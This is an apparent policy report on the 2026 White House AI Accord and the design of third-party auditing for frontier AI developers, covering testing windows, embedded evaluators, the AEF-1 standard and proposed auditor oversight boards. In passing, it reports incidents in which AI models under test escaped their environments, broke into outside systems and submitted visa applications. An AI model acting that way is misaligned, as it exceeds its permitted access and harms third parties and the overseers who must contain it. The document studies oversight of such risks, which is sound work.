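On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), that encourages developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order also involves less federal oversight than a version that fell through two weeks earlier, after companies complained of overregulation.

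NIST and other agencies had 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks. The National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are advanced enough for the order to cover. The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government early access. The order also encourages limited early access for some critical infrastructure operators, which gives them time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit.

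The order forbids agencies from requiring a licence or clearance for AI products. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. If government testers found that a model could break into hospital networks, they could warn the developer and the hospitals, but the developer could still release the model.

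In early August, the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of "up to 30 days", so a company that handed over its model three days before release would apparently still be taking part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has kept the framework private, to the annoyance of smaller developers. Twenty-eight groups later asked Trump to publish it.

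Thirty days is enough time to run automated benchmarks repeatedly and read a good sample of the transcripts. It is probably too short for slower work, such as a study of whether a model helps untrained volunteers plan a biological experiment. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity, and its testing takes place before release, so it is not designed to show whether a company's safeguards still work six months later. The Accord covers more risks and continues after release, but the company chooses who does the checking.

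### What the six companies signed

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX as the signatory because it now owns xAI. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord's title does not mean that it is limited to machines smarter than people. On the same day as the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term.

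The Accord followed a series of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

The text is about a page long, plus a page of signatures. The fullest account is Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries a report by the Indian news agency ANI. Each company has to set up four layers of controls and audits. The last column of this table applies them to an invented incident like those above, in which a model under test gets onto the internet and logs in to a stranger's server.

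| Layer | What the Accord requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Company controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and deployment, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Software notices the connection, raises an alarm and cuts it off |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | The team asks why the model could reach the internet at all |
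| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | An outsider checks whether the alarm is reliable and whether there were similar cases |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the other layers and see that problems are fixed | Independent directors ask for proof of the repair |

The later layers exist because the earlier ones can fail. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team can do little if executives ignore it, but an outside auditor can bypass them by reporting to independent directors.

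Four layers give less protection than they seem to if they all rely on the same records. If the monitoring software never logged the connection to the stranger's server, the internal team would have nothing to investigate, the auditor would find nothing in the logs and the directors would receive a clean report. To avoid this, the auditor needs to test the software directly, for example by staging an escape and checking whether the alarm goes off.

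The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not discrimination. If Brackwater built its hiring software on a signatory's model, the audit might reassure Brackwater that the model was unlikely to carry out cyberattacks, but it would probably contain nothing about whether the model discriminates against older applicants.

Brackwater might not be able to read the audit in any case. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them, although the signatories say the layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

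The companies also promised to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law, but committed to them either way.

### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, Semafor's Ashley Gold reported, citing a Trump administration official, that the government and the companies had agreed on dates. The White House published them that evening in a statement on X. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates came from a meeting between the six companies and the government's AI task force. The dates were the latest development as of 6 December.

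| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Hire an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

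The companies will write the standards, though the government announced the dates. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards", a term that doesn't specify whether the six companies will share one set or each have their own. If each has its own, one company could require staff to investigate every alarm within an hour and another within a week, and both would meet the January deadline.

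The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards they need to audit against exist. An auditor hired early could point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but the more it helps to write them, the more it will later be judging its own work.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The board committees could therefore meet in January, before any auditor has tested anything, and review compliance based on what the company's own staff tell them. The companies only "aim" to hold that meeting.

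The auditor's job has also changed slightly between the two documents. Under the Accord, an "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the company's controls work. The December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report, has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Someone who audits controls might visit twice a year and check that staff dealt with a sample of alarms, whereas monitoring a model's safety would require testing the model itself and continuing to test it as it changed. An accountancy firm might be good at the first job but have nobody qualified for the second.

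### What the task force does

Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its heads. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, is the chair. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

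The task force took its first action before its first official meeting, when its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. They were responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

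The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the companies' last deadline. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, along with related risks, and "model control and accountability", which is the subject closest to the auditors' work.

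Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Participants in the first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force can therefore press the companies and collect information from them, but its announced tasks do not include approving auditors or checking audits.

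Connecting the warning system to the audits could be useful. Suppose an auditor finds that a company had three escapes like the one in the example but told the government about only one. Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, which would have to decide whether to report its own company.

### Assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had made their own arrangements with outside assessors before the December deadlines. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given access much like that of its own employees to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals;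 Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Embedded, within limits agreed for each assessor |
| Scope | METR's autumn reports covered misalignment and how far AI speeds up research | A separate scope for each assessor |
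| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners who work inside large American banks. Both can look around instead of waiting for documents, but their authority differs. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

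Even a narrow right to redact can remove a lot of evidence. In its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind it.

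METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report raises a similar problem. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving outside reviewers access inside companies.

That review also shows how assessing risk differs from auditing controls. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. It attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, and much less to the safeguards. An auditor working under the Accord has to assess the safeguards, so the same company could get a reassuring risk review and a worrying audit in the same month without either being wrong.

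Payment and ownership also affect independence. METR has said in the past that it does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. If it kept to that policy, the companies would have to decide whether an unpaid assessor counts as one they have "hired". Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, announced in April 2025 that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was among its investors. The investment need not bias Goodfire's work, but readers should know about it.

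### Why two reports may not be comparable

Suppose two developers have each had ten serious failures of their safety controls. The first gives its assessor access to everything. The assessor finds eight, the company redacts one, and the public reads about seven. The second limits its assessor to cybersecurity, which accounts for four of the ten failures. The assessor finds three, and the company has one withheld until it fixes the fault, so the public reads about two.

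To the public, the first developer looks more than three times as bad as the second, although both had the same number of failures. The difference comes entirely from the terms of the assessments. A company that gives generous access can therefore end up with a worse reputation than one that does not, which discourages companies from giving it.

The problem would remain even if one assessor examined both companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and presumably brings much the same skills and standards to each. But if it published a longer list of faults for one company, readers would still need to know whether it had examined the same things at both, and what each company had removed.

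Timing adds to the difficulty because developers often change their models and safeguards. If one report appears a week after the work ends and another after three months, the second may describe a system that no longer exists.

Identical terms everywhere would be one solution, but probably a bad one, because Apollo Research and Goodfire are useful partly because they examine different things. It would be enough for every report to begin with the same few facts:

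- which models and systems the assessor examined, and on which dates
- what the assessor asked to see and did not get
- who could change or delay the report, and how much they removed
- who paid, and what other business the assessor has with the company or its rivals

With these facts, a reader could see that the seven failures and the two came from very different searches. The companies could adopt such a list at one of the regular meetings they have promised to hold. The list would reveal no details of a model, and the companies already know all the answers.

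### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have an association where they could agree on such things, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share information about threats and safety practices, and it publishes guidance based on their experience. Its August 2025 technical report on third-party assessments covers how developers can use outside assessors alongside their own checks.

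That guidance could help a signatory decide what to ask an auditor to do. But the Forum does not accredit assessors or supervise their work. Because it is an association of developers, doing so would mean that the companies under assessment were deciding who was fit to assess them.

The Forum has no part in the Accord's four layers or the December deadlines, and its membership differs from the list of signatories. Of the six companies that had joined the Forum by 2024, four signed the Accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Nvidia and xAI signed but had not joined the Forum by 2024. If the signatories held their meetings on standards through the Forum, they would benefit from its earlier work and might draw in Amazon and Microsoft. Starting again separately could leave the American industry with two sets of voluntary guidance on outside assessment.

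### Speed and the case for a voluntary agreement

The best thing about the Accord is its speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have outside auditors within 93 days of signing. The first European standard for the AI Act took more than three years, and the EU's duties for hiring tools do not take effect for another year. An imperfect audit this winter may be worth more than a much better one in 2029 for systems that have already broken into other people's computers.

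The administration also prefers cooperation in principle. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments that sets out expectations. Voluntary commitments are easy to change, which is useful when nobody yet knows the best way to audit an advanced model. By contrast, New York's hiring law shows how a legal duty can lock in one narrow test.

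Trump said the companies are "really going to be policing each other" because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This argument has some merit, since a serious accident at one developer would hurt the others through lost customers or harsh new laws. A joint agreement also makes it easier for each company to be cautious, because none has to fear that it alone is spending time and money on audits.

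But companies can police each other only if they can see what the others are doing. The Accord gives Google no right to read Meta's audit, and each company's report goes to its own directors. The companies' stake in avoiding accidents also did not prevent the incidents that led to the Accord.

People involved in the Accord disagree about how much it achieves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei's description fits the text better, since the companies expect to update the standards and leave room for laws.

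### Nobody has defined an auditor

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the Accord encouraging but objects that it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

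Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design those controls, its objectivity is doubtful. If the main risks were outside the scope, customers may read the report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and accept independent review of their work. Desai would add accreditation "where appropriate".

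Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain if the companies or the government adopted these recommendations. Anyone can check Desai's objection by reading the Accord, which contains no such definitions. Schellman's financial interest matters more in judging the remedy. Accreditation for AI work is most developed for bodies that certify management systems, so if the signatories required it next month, the rule would favour firms like Schellman over evaluators like METR, which may know far more about whether a model can escape from a test.

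Desai partly allows for this. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A new service from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. A signatory could similarly hire an audit firm and an evaluator together and specify which is responsible for each conclusion.

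The companies could agree now on a basic definition of an outside auditor, without waiting for a new profession to develop. The definition could require that an auditor did not design the controls it assesses, earns no more than a small share of its income from the company, and is free to tell the board about anything it was not allowed to see. None of these conditions requires accreditation, and all would apply equally to Schellman and METR.

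### No penalty and no public seat

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalty for missing the December deadlines, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump has called the agreement "morally binding". A company that had not hired an auditor by 31 December would face bad publicity and a difficult conversation with the task force.

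A company that advertised an independent safety audit it had never commissioned could conceivably face legal risk too, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises. The FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force, but the government has not announced that it would treat breaches of the Accord as deception. The case would be much weaker against a company that hired a poor auditor, because the Accord does not define a good one. Bills before Congress would put the auditors themselves under supervision.

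A missed deadline is easier to notice than a company that hires an auditor on time but gives it little access and does not release the report. A penalty for missing the deadline would do nothing about the second problem. Publishing a summary of each audit, including the terms on which the auditor worked, would do more.

The public has no formal role in these arrangements. The companies write the standards, choose the auditors and appoint the directors who read the reports, while the task force consists of government officials. Johnson said that people need to provide "oversight and transparency" and that the companies' leaders would do so. European standards work and the British Consortium, by contrast, both give civil society at least a small formal role.

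Some findings have to stay secret, as with the government's own tests, but outsiders could still help decide what the audits should cover. A hospital association might ask for tests of what happens when an AI agent with access to patient records goes wrong, and a union might ask for checks on whether staff who report a fault are protected from dismissal. The companies have until 31 January to write their minimum standards, which gives them enough time to publish a draft and ask for comments.

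## Proposals for setting and enforcing rules for AI auditors

Under the White House Accord, six American developers are about to hire outside auditors, and each can choose its own. Several groups have proposed rules for these auditors. The proposals range from a voluntary checklist for evaluators to a supervisory board that could fine auditors or take away their accreditation.

### Choosing and paying your own auditor

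A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can get a favorable report even if no one lies. It can ask for a narrow review, or hire a firm known for being easy to work with. The auditor knows that if its report is harsh, it may lose next year's contract and perhaps its access to the developer's models.

Imagine two developers, Ostrey and Fenwold, that each commission a review.

| | Ostrey | Fenwold |
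|---|---|---|
| Length of review | Three weeks | Five months |
| Systems covered | The public chatbot | The chatbot, two unreleased models and an agent that staff use to write code |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, theft of the models and unintended behaviour |
| Access | The same as a paying customer's | Logs, incident records, staff interviews and versions without safeguards |
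| Result | No serious problems | Eleven weaknesses |

Both companies truthfully announce that they have undergone an "independent assessment", so a hospital that reads only the announcements can't tell the reviews apart. If it also reads the results, it may well choose Ostrey, even though no one has examined Ostrey's unreleased models.

Outside assessments can do more than check a developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three purposes for them: confirming a developer's claims, making its methods more robust and supplementing its expertise. A biologist who helps a developer design a test serves the third purpose, but may not have checked any claim.

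Rules in other fields limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to copy in AI because there are so few leading developers. An auditor that earned all its income from these developers in equal shares would need seven clients to stay under 15%, and only six companies signed the Accord. The auditor would have to find other work, or the limit would have to be higher.

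### The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four assessors that now work inside OpenAI. These staff know the work well, and their organisations could benefit from more demand for audits.

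Under the proposal, auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

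- The auditor tests the well-behaved public product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
- Each component is safe alone, but they are dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not.

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates.

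| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems in more depth, sample logs, past incidents and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
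| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

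Ostrey's review would be AAL-1 at best, while Fenwold's would be close to AAL-2. If both had to print the level on the first page, the hospital could see that the eleven weaknesses Fenwold found came from a much deeper search. But the levels are still only roughly defined, and two auditors could give the same work different levels. A developer would then have a reason to hire the one who gives the higher level.

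Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

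### Accrediting auditors and paying them

The paper's proposed accreditation programme would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment. An organisation could earn accreditation through its qualified staff and quality-control procedures. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics and graduate students help while they train.

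The endorsements would avoid the weakness of a single-category register, which Britain may yet create. A lead auditor would bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. Someone would still need to stop well-known firms from signing work that subcontractors had done, and a personal signature from the lead auditor might help.

Accreditation does little about incentives, so Brundage and colleagues also propose rules on independence. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit, payment could not depend on the result, and people moving between developers and auditors would face a waiting period. Because there are few experts, a recent employee of the developer might still work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

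Payment is the hardest part, because even if an auditor's fee this year does not depend on the result, next year's contract might. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 it would require someone other than the audited company to pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

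A clearinghouse could charge every developer a fee based on its size and assign the auditors itself. A developer's fee would then not depend on whether its auditor was strict or lenient. But the clearinghouse would have great power over auditors' livelihoods, and developers would have strong reason to lobby it.

### A board to audit the auditors

For enforcement, Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit would have put those fees at risk.

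The AI audit board would be a non-profit so that it could pay more than a government agency and compete with rich companies for staff. It would write standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work. For example, it could give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion. The board could fine bad auditors, revoke their accreditation or refer them for prosecution or other enforcement. Governments would have the final say on its standards.

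The paper recommends giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no one state controls the board. It does not set out a procedure, and the details matter a good deal. On a nine-member board with three members each from the United States, Britain and Japan, for example, members would probably follow their own government's instructions if it could dismiss them at will. Requiring two governments to agree to a dismissal would make members more independent, but it would also make it harder to remove an incompetent one.

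The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has been able to remove board members without showing serious misconduct, and it dismissed the chairman in 2021.

American law would also make shared appointments difficult. Under the Constitution, generally only the president, the courts and heads of departments can appoint officials with significant federal power. A board with members chosen by the British and Japanese governments therefore probably could not fine an American auditor under federal law. It might be more workable for an international board to write the standards and for each country's regulator to adopt and enforce them. That would fit the paper's suggestion that standards could vary by jurisdiction.

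The paper's other safeguards against capture are varied funding, transparent rules on conflicts of interest, and "significant representation" on the board from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The board requirement is too vague, because two outsiders on a board of nine might count as significant and still lose every vote. The law that created the PCAOB sets a firmer rule by requiring that exactly two of the board's five members be current or former certified public accountants, which leaves accountants in the minority.

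Such a board would take years to set up. In the meantime, the paper recommends that companies, charities, investors and insurers pay for watchdogs to publish regular reports on the number and quality of audits. The watchdogs would check, among other things, whether evaluations met an existing standard called AEF-1.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the standard comes from the organisations that have to follow it.

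The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. Its main conditions fall under three headings:

- **Access:** the agreement between the two sides should state what the evaluator may do with its access, and the evaluator should report any limits on it.
- **Independence:** the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must be free to choose its methods and measures.
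- **Transparency:** readers should learn who did the work, what it covered, what restrictions applied to publication and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had.

AEF-1 would help with Ostrey and Fenwold, because Ostrey's evaluator would have to report that it had only a customer's access. But AEF-1 sets no minimum depth for a review, so a three-week review can meet the standard if the evaluator is open about the review's limits.

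METR has used the checklist in at least two reports in 2026, one in May on risks from frontier AI and one in November on Anthropic's research. Adan and colleagues also applied AEF-1 in their study of who can evaluate AI independently. They found that it didn't fully fit some of their cases because it was written for outsiders evaluating a developer's system.

The most detailed criticism is in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, but not someone who resigned last month, recently finished a consulting job or is negotiating for a new one. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

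METR's reports illustrate the problem. One evaluator on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer to the employment question was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR did tell readers about the talks, but readers who saw only the checklist would not have known about them. The checklist also did not mention that one contributor to the May report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left that company.

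AEF-1 also does not expressly rule out control of the evaluator by competitors of the developer under evaluation, only control by that developer. If Fenwold controlled the firm that evaluated its rival Ostrey, the firm would have to disclose Fenwold's stake, but that stake would not make it fail the independence condition. Guideline panels in American heart medicine offer a useful precedent. A panellist with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

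Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties through family, friends and donors, and cannot deal with evaluators' hope of being invited back. Any disclosure rule would struggle with that hope, since every evaluator has it. AEF-1's gap on employment is much easier to close. The scarcity of experts is a reason not to ban former employees, but asking them to list four years of jobs and job offers would not exclude anybody.

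The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, goes further in some respects than the forum's earlier work. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, which covers rivals as well as the company under evaluation. The letter also asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

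Contracts could make such conditions enforceable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot cut access when the evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that letting a developer control an evaluator's notes could weaken the review. Ostrey might reasonably require evaluators to keep their notes on its laptops for security, but it should not be able to read or delete them.

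### Legal routes in the United States

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals from states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. The proposals differ on what an assessor is. Some would require audits of particular uses, as New York City does for hiring tools. Others would create a single testing organisation, place outsiders inside AI developers or have a government body approve systems before release.

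Another group of proposals relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify models against specific claims or requirements. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act takes this approach. In some versions, a government sets the level of risk that developers must stay below, and the private bodies work out how to meet that limit and how to check compliance. This makes good use of private expertise, but if developers can choose among competing verifiers, the incentive problem returns. Ostrey would look for the verifier with the easiest tests, and verifiers that wanted its business would have a reason to make their tests easier.

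By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which The Next Web described in October after Politico published it.

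| Proposal | Who assesses, or on what basis | What could follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations under the new regulator, with no binding federal safety standards | The government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A review before the release of an advanced model | The developer does not get approval to release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government blocks the model, and developers are liable for unintended actions that affect third parties |
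| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government can block the model if it shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act addresses the incentive problem most directly, because a government evaluator would not depend on Ostrey for next year's contract and Ostrey could not replace one it disliked. But government evaluators can come under political pressure, and agencies may struggle to match developers' salaries. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

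Anthropic's draft would be quicker to apply because evaluators would not have to wait for licences. Like the Accord, it would leave open who is competent to evaluate. The draft also sets a high threshold for blocking a model. If an evaluator found that Ostrey's safeguards failed one time in ten, the government might agree that this was serious but still be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

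Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body license AI auditors. Companies could continue to pay their auditors at first, but preferably not for long. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Auditors that did bad work could lose their accreditation.

The consequences for a developer are less clear, because few laws contain safety standards that it could fail to meet. The paper suggests starting with government purchasing. A health department, for example, could refuse to buy a system that has not been audited at a stated level. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to governments, so the paper also discusses a general legal duty to be audited but does not settle on a design.

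Another choice is whether to shield auditors and developers from liability. Auditors are usually much smaller than the developers they audit, and a lawsuit over a critical report could ruin an auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore support legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. They are much more cautious about protecting developers. If Ostrey escaped liability because it had commissioned a three-week review, people harmed by its unreleased models would be worse off than if there had been no audit.

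The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a law whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A federal law on catastrophic risks could be just as narrow in a different way if, like the Accord, it left out discrimination.

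Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A market route from accountants and AIUC

Customers can demand assurance without waiting for Congress. The accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) now offer a joint product for AI agents that combines two existing services. Desai calls it a promising step.

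One part is a SOC 2 examination, in which an independent accountant checks a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy and confidentiality. American firms already ask their software suppliers for SOC 2 reports. The other part is AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of the agent itself, repeated every quarter as risks change.

Brackwater, which makes hiring software, might sell an agent that reads applications and emails candidates. An accountant and technical testers could run separate checks, neither of which would replace the other. The accountant could check who at Brackwater can see applicants' data and whether the company removes access when staff leave. The testers could try to trick the agent into sending one candidate's details to another.

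If a fault appears on a random day and the next test is certain to catch it, it will go unnoticed for about six months on average with annual tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. But if Brackwater updates its agent every week, most versions will never get a full test. The continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover more of those versions, but it would cost more.

The weakness is that Brackwater chooses whether to buy the product and, within limits, what the accountant examines. Customers are likely to insist on protection for their own data but, as with bias audits, not on tests that mainly benefit rejected applicants. AIUC also has an interest because it sells certification, and two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Desai also points out that better methods cannot guarantee a credible result if the assessor is not independent.

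### What the accounting board achieved

The evidence on the PCAOB suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work, but many audits remain poor. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States provide a good test, because some governments, including China's, blocked American inspectors for years. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive than auditors the inspectors could not reach. The two groups worked in different countries, which might explain part of the gap, but they had not differed in this way before inspections began.

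The board also drove out some low-quality auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law. These firms were lower quality on average than those that stayed, and the auditors that took over their clients were more willing to give warnings.

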